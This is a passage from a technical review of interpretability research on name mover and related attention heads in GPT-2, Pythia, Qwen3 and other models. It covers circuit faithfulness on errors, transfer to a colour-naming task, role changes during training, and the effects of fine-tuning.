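The model makes some mistakes even without added sentences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 small gave S a higher logit than IO on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of those errors, the circuit chose the right name.

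When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similarly small margin, the circuit gave the same answer as the model for 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. They matched the margins because the circuit and the model might be expected to give different answers on close calls, where a small change can tip the result.

They then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Raising the subject's logit reproduced 20%, with about the same loss of agreement on correct answers. The added heads therefore do more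 than make the circuit favour "John" in general.

The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and Zhang and colleagues traced two ways in which the added heads cause them:

- **The object word changes the S-inhibition heads' output.** In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", information from "bone" changes how these heads read S2, and the name movers then copy "Courtney". Putting only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the information from the object with information from "snack" corrected 107, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the researchers kept the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed.
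- **Five heads in layer 0 change the keys at IO.** The name movers then attend less to the right name, and the negative name movers attend to it more. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

The original search assumed that the key at IO holds little information relevant to the task. That may be true of most prompts, but the second finding shows that on some prompts this information helps decide the answer. In both cases the name movers still copy what they attend to, and the error occurs because they attend to the wrong token. The isolated circuit avoids these errors for much the same reason as in S2 hacking, because the ablation removes information that misleads the full model.

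Earlier work had suggested that the object matters. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which the IOI circuit's output distribution differs most from the model's. It paired 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 three-name prompts, which supplied the replacement outputs for everything outside the circuit. In the worst case, the IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

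uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst cases often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that some heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten worst pairs contain only six different IOI prompts, though, and three of those are about a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the replacement prompt has only names that are usually men's, so gender could explain the pattern as well as romance. Mismatched objects and places also account for much of the average divergence, which fell from 5.15 to 0.59 when the paired prompts shared them. Even then, the worst cases were more than 15 standard deviations from the average.

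### Why one audit found far more errors

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of IOI prompts right, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues required only that IO score higher than S. The 2026 paper requires the model's first word to be exactly the right name, so "the" counts as a failure even if "Mary" scores far above "John".

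In the audit, 61 of 300 prompts failed. At Wang and colleagues' rate, S would be ahead of IO on only about two of the 300. The other failures probably have little to do with the choice between the names, so they aren't evidence against the name mover explanation.

Most of the failures came from prompts in which someone gave "the keys". The model failed 42 of these 45 prompts, and only 19 of the other 255. This may be because "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the house". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they took their objects from Wang and colleagues' lists, but "keys" isn't among the eight objects in the version of the dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used. The published IOI results may therefore not have this problem.

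The audit also looked for a cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder that splits the residual stream before layer 8 into 24,576 features. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled as responding to cryptographic keys. Removing it on the 45 "keys" prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. On new prompts generated with four other random seeds, the model still failed the "keys" prompts at least 75% of the time, but a different feature had the strongest association with failure each time. The feature seems to respond to the word "keys" but not to cause the failures.

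### Different circuits for different inputs

All these studies start from one circuit for the whole task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method starts from heads that directly affect the answer and finds the signals that make each one attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, depending on whether IO or the subject came first in the prompt. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the templates.

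Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups, but the signals it receives at END point in roughly opposite directions in the two groups. When the subject comes first, four heads mark IO with a signal that an automatic system labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at END, and 9.9 attends to the matching name. When IO comes first, the system labelled the signals as more general cues about sentence structure.

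Franco and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms feed the same head. The opposite directions alone don't establish this, because Merullo and colleagues had found that a single direction can steer head 9.9 away from the first name or the second, depending on its sign. The opposite signals could therefore be two settings of one mechanism. The different labels are some evidence of a larger difference, but a language model wrote and judged them, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

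*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that different templates for the same task lead to different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on tasks including IOI. To tell whether different circuits mean different mechanisms, researchers have to test each circuit on prompts from the other template.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this on a simpler task that involves no names, so it doesn't test name movers. The model sees a sequence of tokens such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

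The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the search itself. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. To check the method, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected a difference in those models. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside one head, where Franco and colleagues found differences.

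Changing the sentence can matter more than changing how common the words are. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made versions of the IOI task that differed in the number of people, the grammar or the use of letters in place of names. They tested seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one version's circuit worked on the other version's prompts, and in the seventh, neither did.

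A high faithfulness score can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the search on the mixture had combined two mechanisms into one faithful circuit.

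The pair of IOI versions whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction is the strongest evidence that GPT-2 small has more than one mechanism for the task. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, but it may mean that one circuit contains the other's mechanism and something more, much as Nainani and colleagues' larger circuits contain the original 26 heads and the extra connections from the repeated "Mary".

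## Testing the same heads on a different task

Wang and colleagues found the name movers in sentences about two people, so the heads might be part of a mechanism that works only on such sentences. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues repeated the search on a task with no people in it, to see whether a model would use the same heads.

### Naming the colour of an object

Each prompt describes three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The prompt ends with "A:", so if the question is about the pencil, the next word should be "blue". A solved example about another set of objects comes first, to show the model that the answer is a colour. The objects come from a list of 17 household items and the colours from a list of eight, with no repeats within a set of three.

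GPT-2 small did badly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. It answered only 49.6% of 1,000 prompts correctly. It always named one of the three colours in the set it was asked about, so random guessing among them would have been correct 33% of the time. Success therefore depends on choosing the right candidate, as in the IOI task.

The researchers first had to find the IOI circuit in the larger model, which scored IO above the other name on all 1,000 of their sentences. They used path patching, with a second prompt that made the other person the giver, and worked backwards from the output. They found a set of mover heads that affected the logits, then heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (13.14 in parts of the appendix), which affected the movers' queries, and finally duplicate token and induction heads, which affected the values of those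 three heads. The three heads play the same role as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, and the paper calls them inhibition heads. The main difference from the smaller model was that negative mover head 19.1 helped with the task.

### The same movers, directed by other heads

For the coloured objects, the second prompt in each pair asked about a different object in the same set. Many of the heads that directly affected the logits were the IOI movers, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. At the final colon, they attend to the colour words and raise each colour's logit roughly in line with the attention they give it. This fits Elhelo and Geva's finding that one mover head can implement many relations.

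The heads' importance differs between the tasks. On the colours task, head 15.14 contributes the most to the logit difference (28%), followed by 16.15 (13%). Head 18.5 is much more important for IOI. Head 19.1, which had the largest effect of any head on IOI, contributes only about 1% on the colours task, where it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt.

The largest change is in what directs the movers, whose queries now depend mainly on heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, and less on 13.3. Merullo and colleagues call these four content gatherer heads. From the final colon, they attend to the question, mostly to the second "pencil" and to "color". They attend to the object whose colour the movers should find, whereas inhibition heads attend to a word the movers should avoid. Attention weights sum to one, so either kind of head can shift a mover's attention towards "blue", and the mover's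 attention pattern alone doesn't always reveal which kind caused the shift.

The gatherers in turn depend on duplicate token and induction heads such as 6.4 and 9.3. As in IOI, these heads attend from the second mention of a word, here "pencil", to the first mention or the word after it. The movers can't find "blue" by matching on "pencil", because "blue" comes before "pencil" in the list and its key contains nothing about the pencil. The query must instead pick out "blue" by its place in the list or by the colour itself, and the patching experiments don't distinguish between these.

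To test the gatherers, the researchers blocked their attention from the final colon to the words in the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance because the standard error with 1,000 prompts is about 1.5 percentage points. When they did the same to three separate draws of three random heads from the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9%.

Blocking only the object's name had about the same effect as blocking the whole question, and so did setting the gatherers' outputs to zero. Blocking only "color" did no harm. The prompt shows in several other places that the answer is a colour, so this result doesn't settle whether the gatherers use that word.

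The model's score near one third could come from picking at random or from favouring one position in the list, for example by always naming the last colour. The movers' attention suggests some preference for position. After the blocking, the five main movers attended less to the right colour and more to the wrong ones when the right colour came first or third in the list, but not when it came second.

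### How much of the circuit is shared

Merullo and colleagues put the overlap between the two circuits at 78%, because 25 of the 32 heads found for either task were found for both. At each stage of the search, they kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects, which gave 29 heads for IOI and 28 for the coloured objects. Three inhibition heads and head 19.1 are only on the IOI list, and three content gatherers are only on the coloured-objects list. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from 384 heads, would share about two heads.

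The researchers chose 2% because it was the smallest cut-off that included the heads they considered part of each circuit. A different cut-off could give a very different overlap. Suppose two tasks share their six most important heads and no others. Keeping six heads per task gives an overlap of 100%. Keeping eight gives 6 out of 10, or 60%, and keeping twelve gives 6 out of 18, or 33%. It is also unclear how the rule produced the published count, because three stages of about eight heads each can give only about 24 heads per task.

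The overlap between tasks also depends on model size. In GPT-2 large, five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effects on the logits are the same for both tasks, but in GPT-2 XL none are. Four of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still act as movers on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both, so two tasks can rely on different heads of the same kind.

For comparison, the researchers looked for circuits for two less similar tasks in GPT-2 medium. In one, the model has to give a year later than a given year, and in the other, the capital of a country. They reported the shared components as a percentage of each new circuit alone. The 78% was calculated differently, so the last column puts all three results on the same scale.

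| Task compared with coloured objects | Components in its circuit | Shared | Share of its own circuit | Share of both circuits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 29 | 25 | 86% | 78% |
| Later year | 18 | 4 | 22% | about 10% |
| Capital city | 16 | 4 | 25% | 10% |

The figures are low partly because the researchers didn't search for MLPs in the first two tasks, and MLPs make up half or more of the last two circuits. Counting only attention heads, the coloured-objects circuit contains four of the nine heads in the later-year circuit and four of the seven in the capitals circuit. All four heads it shares with the capitals circuit are movers. They attend to the country and raise the logit of its capital, so in this task they write a related word instead of copying the one they attend to.

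Mover heads may be useful in most tasks, in which case two tasks sharing them is weak evidence that the model solves both the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises this objection to the 78% figure. It compares circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Under one search method, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, by the same measure as the 78% figure. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

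These circuits include MLPs, which account for most of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which only three were attention heads. One of the three attends mainly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to words relevant to the current task. A mover head would also attend to such words, but this doesn't establish that the two heads copy them. The objection therefore weakens the 78% figure, but it doesn't show that two unrelated tasks would share as many heads. A second search method gave circuits that overlapped with those of the first by only 23% on the same task, so an overlap is meaningful only between circuits found by the same method.

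The published roles may also not divide up the heads well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applied its test of swapping weights between heads to 27 heads of the coloured-objects circuit, which it lists as 11 movers, seven content gatherers and nine duplicate token or induction heads. These groups scored 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1 on which the IOI groups scored 0.21. That is well above the −0.28 for random groups, but it means that a head was hardly more interchangeable with others in its group than with heads outside it. The paper's list of movers also omits head 18.5, one of the five shared movers named above.

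### Repairing the circuit by hand

The inhibition heads are active in the coloured-objects task, but they don't help. Head 12.3 spreads its attention over the answer to the solved example and all three colours in the test set, including the right one. Replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with those from another prompt raised the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that these heads would help if they attended only to the wrong colours, as they attend only to the wrong name in IOI. So they fixed the attention of the three inhibition heads and negative mover 19.1 from the final colon. In the pencil example, they split each head's attention equally between "black" and "yellow". They let the rest of the model run normally.

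| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy | Net gain in correct answers, out of 504 errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | – |
| 19.1 | 78.1% | 285 |
| 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | 81.5% | 319 |
| All four | 93.7% | 441 |

With all four heads forced, the model made no new mistakes. The separate gains add up to more than 504, so at least 100 of the errors disappeared under either change alone.

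The result for head 19.1 is less surprising because pointing it at the wrong colours lowers their logits directly, without another head having to respond, whereas the inhibition heads should work mainly by redirecting the movers. Head 12.3 also directly lowers the logits of the words it attends to, but the researchers judged this effect too small to explain the gain.

When the researchers forced the inhibition heads, the movers' attention fell by 8.7% on average for the wrong colours and rose by 2.7% for the right one. If both figures are percentage points, most of the attention that left the wrong colours went to other words in the prompt, as one would expect if the inhibition heads lower some attention scores without raising any. The movers' contribution to the right answer also roughly tripled. Among all heads except the four the researchers had altered, those with the largest direct effects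 before the repair tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

The comparison of the mover heads before and after the repair covers only the 496 prompts that the model already answered correctly before it. This makes it a fair comparison of the same kind of prompt, but it leaves out the prompts whose answers the repair corrected. The explanation for those corrections is therefore an inference from other prompts.

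As in the Laundry List experiment by Merullo and colleagues, the experimenter supplied the knowledge of which colours were wrong. Lowering the logits of the two wrong colours would be enough to reach 100% accuracy, so the 93.7% doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could solve the task by itself. The evidence is that changing where three heads in layers 12 and 13 attend shifted the mover heads' attention in the direction the IOI circuit predicts, on prompts with colours instead of names. The link between the two kinds of head is therefore not specific to sentences about people. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would show whether the effect is specific to these three.

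The repair doesn't show that the model normally uses this link to name colours, and the slight harm from the unaltered inhibition heads suggests that it doesn't. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about the question arrives too late. The layer numbers make this plausible, because head 12.3 can use what gatherers 11.6 and 11.7 write, but not the output of 12.15, which runs in parallel with it. If timing is the problem, a deeper model with more inhibition-like heads in its later layers should make fewer of these errors.

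Some other errors occur because mover head 19.15 attends too readily to "brown" and, to a lesser extent, "orange". It promotes "brown" even when the word appears only in the solved example. The model is also biased towards certain positions in the list.

### When a shared head changes its effect

The repair suggests that an inhibition head affects a mover in much the same way in both tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested how far such effects stay the same in five newer models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts list which of three arrows are present in a small graph with points A, B and C. For the same graph, one instruction asks whether both A→B and B→C are present, and another asks only about A→C.

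Researchers raised and lowered one head's output by a set amount and measured how later heads responded. In the smallest model, when the instruction changed, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled, and its influence on the second went from clearly negative to almost zero.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also switched the task without changing the text. They added a vector to the early residual stream, which made the models answer about the second fact when the prompt asked about the first. The answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two facts had different answers, and stayed correct on all 512 where they had the same one. With the vector added, the two later heads they followed responded mainly to the second fact.

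A mover head would behave like this without any change in function, because it copies from wherever it attends. The researchers selected heads for their contribution to the answer and didn't classify them as movers. Their result on how heads affect later heads is harder to reconcile with fixed roles. To predict how a change in one head would alter a later one, they fitted one rule before the switch and one after it. Using the rule for the current task instead of the average of the two cut the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. An overlap score can't detect such differences, because it counts a head as shared regardless of how it affects later heads.

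### Copying names with the late layers

The main movers in GPT-2 medium are in layers 14 to 19 of 24. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, asked which of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B do the copying. They used 100 names, nearly all of famous people, in five short prompts. One prompt introduces Einstein as a friend and then asks for the friend's name. They counted exact copies separately from answers that named the same person in other words, such as "Albert".

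Their first method lets the end of the prompt read the name only within a chosen block of layers. It joins three runs:

1. Run the prompt with "Einstein" up to the start of the block, and save the vector at the name.
2. Put this vector into a run through the block, and save the vector at the end of the prompt when the block finishes.
3. Put that second vector into a run on a prompt with a stand-in word instead of the name, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

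Blocks of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the model never recovered the name. Blocks in the second half did, with success peaking around layer 20 and again near the end. Around layer 24, success dropped sharply for blocks of 8 and 10 layers. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the model run normally but removed attention to the name in eight layers at a time. This did the most harm just past the middle and at the end, and little harm around layer 24.

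The early layers still seem to play some part. Success generally rose when the layers outside the block could attend to the name's position, even though it held only the stand-in word. He and colleagues conclude that early attention to this position prepares the later layers to read it. Alternatively, removing attention altogether may disturb the model more than letting it read the wrong word.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the context tokens, the other words in the prompt, from attending to the name, but let the end of the prompt attend to everything. They set selected attention weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. The model then often failed to copy the exact name. Almost half the time it gave another form, such as "George" for "Orwell".

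In two of the five prompts, it often gave a wrong answer instead. When asked which item in a list that included "mouse" and "Nobel" was a person's name, it answered "Mouse". In both prompts, attention from the end of the prompt to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. Restoring that attention to its normal values brought back the right person in almost every case, though not always the exact name. The context words therefore help direct later attention to the name, much as the content gatherers direct the movers in GPT-2 medium. But He and colleagues worked with whole layers, so they can't say which heads do either job.

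This also limits the claim that late layers can copy on their own. The block experiments also cut the context words off from the name, and the researchers first removed prompts where this cut alone produced a wrong name or garbled text. They used only one-token names and four of the five prompts, and they counted "Albert" as a success. The results show which layers can recover a person's identity when the context isn't needed, but they don't show that these layers are enough to copy the exact word.

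Letting the context words attend to the name in just two layers restored much of the exact copying in the two worst prompts, and layers 5 and 6 worked best overall. When the researchers instead stopped the end of the prompt from attending to the name, so that it could attend only to the context, nearly all answers were wrong. The context words therefore don't seem to hold a copy of the name.

Adding a true description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced more correct answers, though most were still wrong. Adding a false description or "a human" did not help. He et al. conclude that a fitting description can store information about the name. But the names are so famous that the model may also be able to guess Einstein from "a physicist" alone. Keeping the description but blocking its attention to the name would distinguish between these explanations.

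## Looking for mover heads in other models and during training

The claim that a model "still has its name movers" after more training, or that a larger model "has them too", can mean three things. Each needs a different measurement:

| Claim | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same head persists | Pick one head and repeat the attention, copying and patching tests on it at every checkpoint | The head stops passing while the model still solves the task |
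| Some head fills the same role | Run the tests on every head, at each checkpoint or in each model | No head passes |
| The model uses the same algorithm | Patch the connections between roles and measure how much of the effect they carry | Movers exist, but something else steers them |

A model can keep using the same algorithm while the heads that carry it out change. It can also have heads that copy names without having the rest of the algorithm.

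Only the claims about roles and algorithms make sense between two separately trained models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 3.1 in one model to match head 3.1 in another. Trott suggests five ways components of two models might correspond. They might do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Doing the same job is the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four can make the match more convincing.

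As a test case, Trott measured how strongly attention heads attended to the immediately preceding token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly every run, the head with the strongest such attention appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Its layer varied much more between runs. Trott measured only attention, so these results show when and where an attention pattern forms, but not whether the heads do the same job.

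### Name movers during Pythia's training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) published the fullest study of mover heads over training, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used the 154 saved checkpoints of each Pythia model, which cover 300 billion tokens of training. They tested the models on IOI and three other tasks: choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they used a gradient-based method to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

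They then scored the heads in each circuit, using Wang and colleagues' copy score for name movers and McDougall and colleagues' test with a reduced version of the head for copy suppression. Name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

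Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the model's main successor head (a head that promotes "Friday" as the next output after "Thursday"), lost that function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. Performance on the tasks stayed level. Tigges and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how often such handovers happen, but components entered or left the circuits throughout training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a similar pattern, which it calls "passing the baton", in heads that help a model interpret ambiguous nouns.

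To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the IOI circuit. For each step, they calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{expected roles}} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

where $e_h$ is the effect of patching head $h$ on that step. The expected roles are name movers and suppressing heads for the direct effect on the logits, S-inhibition heads for the effect on the name movers, and induction and duplicate token heads for the effect on the S-inhibition heads. Suppose the heads with the expected roles have effects of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.7, and the effects of all other heads add up to 0.5 in absolute size. The share is then 3.0 out of 3.5, or 86%. It stays at 86% if the strongest head loses its role and another takes over with the same effect.

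Once all the roles had appeared, the shares changed little in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not change sharply when head 4.6 stopped acting as a name mover. Some details differed between model sizes. For example, the circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads.

The stable shares are good evidence that the same kinds of heads matter at each step, but two choices in the method limit that evidence. A head needed a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover, and in GPT-2 small the average head scores just under 20%. If Pythia is similar, heads were selected mainly by the patching test. The share for the last step also combines name movers with suppressing heads and ignores the sign of their effects, so a model could shift from copying "Mary" to suppressing "John" without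 changing the share.

### How much a circuit changes

Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits' components directly, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and it was used to calculate the 78% overlap between two tasks in GPT-2 medium. Suppose a circuit contains heads 4.6, 8.2, 8.9 and 9.1 at one checkpoint, and 8.2, 8.9, 9.1 and 10.7 at the next. The circuits share three of five heads, so the similarity is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if 10.7 did exactly what 4.6 used to do, so the measure shows whether the same heads persist, but not whether the role or the algorithm persists.

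Circuits in larger models were generally more similar to those at earlier checkpoints and had fewer sudden changes. Circuits in the models with 70 and 160 million parameters fluctuated most. The circuit for the pronoun task sometimes changed greatly even late in training.

Large circuits can have a high similarity partly by chance. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $p$ of a model's components, their expected similarity is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 when $p$ is 0.1 but 0.33 when $p$ is 0.5. The comparison between model sizes would therefore be easier to interpret alongside the similarity of random circuits of the same sizes.

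Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.72 for IOI and for verb agreement, 0.9 for years and 0.6 for pronouns, although these figures come from only a few models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a larger model spreads a role over more heads instead of making each head more specialised. Circuit size showed no consistent trend during training.

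### Copying comes before choosing

Name movers can emerge before a model chooses the right name. Dahiya and Blondin found that after 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on only 31.7% of IOI prompts. The mean logit difference is −0.753. The model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling during this period, so the problem wouldn't show up in the loss. The dip in IOI accuracy also occurred in all nine other training runs they checked, which varied the random seed, data order or starting weights.

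To find the cause, they selected 21 heads whose removal improved the answer, then tested whether these heads copy. They replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at S1, using those from a prompt with a different name there. The logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26, so the heads were copying whichever name was at S1.

Head 4.6 is one of the 21, and Tigges and colleagues classify it as a name mover from about this point in training. It is also among the five heads that wrote most strongly towards the repeated name. These results are consistent because the copy score doesn't depend on which name a head attends to. Head 5.9, the later successor head, is also among the five. As a group, the 21 heads eventually started to help the model answer correctly, possibly because later steering directed their copying towards the right name.

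The early model falls short in large part because it lacks the ability to suppress the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained weights of a single suppressing head into the step-2,000 model, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, closing 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same operation closed 68% of the gap in the model with 410 million parameters and 41% in the model with 1 billion.

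Dahiya and Blondin found signs of a similar order in two other model families, but they don't claim that these models share Pythia's circuit. In two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, removing information about the repetition helped at step 1,500 but hurt by the end of training. The most important suppressing head differed between the two runs. OLMo-1B had a similar reversal, though the early benefit was only 0.045.

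A model can learn to copy names without learning which name to copy. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a model with one layer and one head on a version of IOI with six possible names. The head's OV circuit raised the logit of each name it read, but the head attended about equally to both names in the prompt. The model gave each of the two a probability of about 0.5.

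### Fine-tuning the IOI circuit

Fine-tuning starts from a working circuit, so researchers can follow the same numbered heads from the original model. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences and repeated Wang and colleagues' circuit search at several stages. The last column below gives the result of running only the original circuit's heads in the fine-tuned model, calculated from the paper's figures assuming that the newly added heads help.

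| Passes through the data | Logit difference, full model | New circuit | Original circuit's heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | – | 3.10 |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.8 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.2 |

The original heads produced about 81% of the new circuit's logit difference after three passes and 98% after 100. Fine-tuning therefore mostly strengthened the existing heads. Name mover 9.9 attended less to the subject and wrote more strongly towards "Mary". Backup head 10.10 began to behave like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes.

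The negative name movers became stronger too, even though "Mary" is always the right answer in this training data. Chhabra and colleagues found this counterintuitive. Copy suppression may explain it, because the name movers now promote "Mary" more strongly.

Training on other text had much smaller effects. The logit difference was 5.39 in a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, 4.5 in one trained on mathematics and 3.46 in one trained on Wikipedia articles. The circuits found in these models still recovered at least 96.8% of the logit difference, so further training can leave the algorithm in place without strengthening it.

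The researchers also trained the model on three corrupted versions of the sentences:

- **A random name at the end.** "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca" became "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". After three passes, "Mary" was still the top answer to a prompt about Mary and John, but its logit was only 0.3 above that of "Elizabeth", a name not in the prompt. The name movers no longer copied the indirect object, which Chhabra and colleagues trace to S-inhibition heads that now turned attention away from both names.
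- **The subject at the end.** The sentence became "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the logit difference was −11.06. Head 9.9 now raised the subject's logit and lowered the indirect object's, and the negative name movers suppressed the subject instead.
- **A random name at S2.** The sentence became "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca". The researchers found no significant change in the mechanism.

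The name movers may still be able to copy after training on random final names. If the S-inhibition heads are the cause, the name movers might still have high copy scores but no longer attend to either name. Measuring copy scores and attention patterns in the damaged model would distinguish a head that can't copy from one that has nothing suitable to attend to.

A change in what a head attends to can give its existing ability a new use. For example, head 8.11 can copy names but plays no part in the original IOI circuit. After the model was trained on sentences that end with the subject, the head became a mover head for the subject. When Chhabra and colleagues put the head's new attention pattern into the original model, that model did worse on IOI.

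They then retrained the damaged models on correct sentences. After three to five passes, both models had recovered the original mechanism, and head 9.9 again copied the indirect object, more strongly than before the damage. The circuits found in the two recovered models had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity. The same heads can return to their old roles, but the correct sentences also train the model directly on the task. Training a model that never had the circuit in the same way would show how much the recovery depends on what survived the damage.

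Self-repair after ablating head 9.9 also grew as the model trained on correct IOI sentences, roughly linearly with training time until an abrupt change. The researchers used Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible, but did not test this.

The measure can grow even if the model doesn't get better at compensating, because head 9.9 contributes more after fine-tuning. In the TransformerLens example, the self-repair after removing 9.9 was 2.36, or 79% of the head's contribution. If the contribution doubled and the model still made up 79% of it, the self-repair would double to 4.72. A growing percentage would be stronger evidence that compensation had improved.

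### Movers in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama-3.2

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found mover-like heads in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using a task without names. They gave each model short sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, then asked for the label of a new sentence. In each model, a set of heads in the later layers, which they call reader heads, attends from the final position to the labels of earlier sentences of the same class as the new one and copies those labels.

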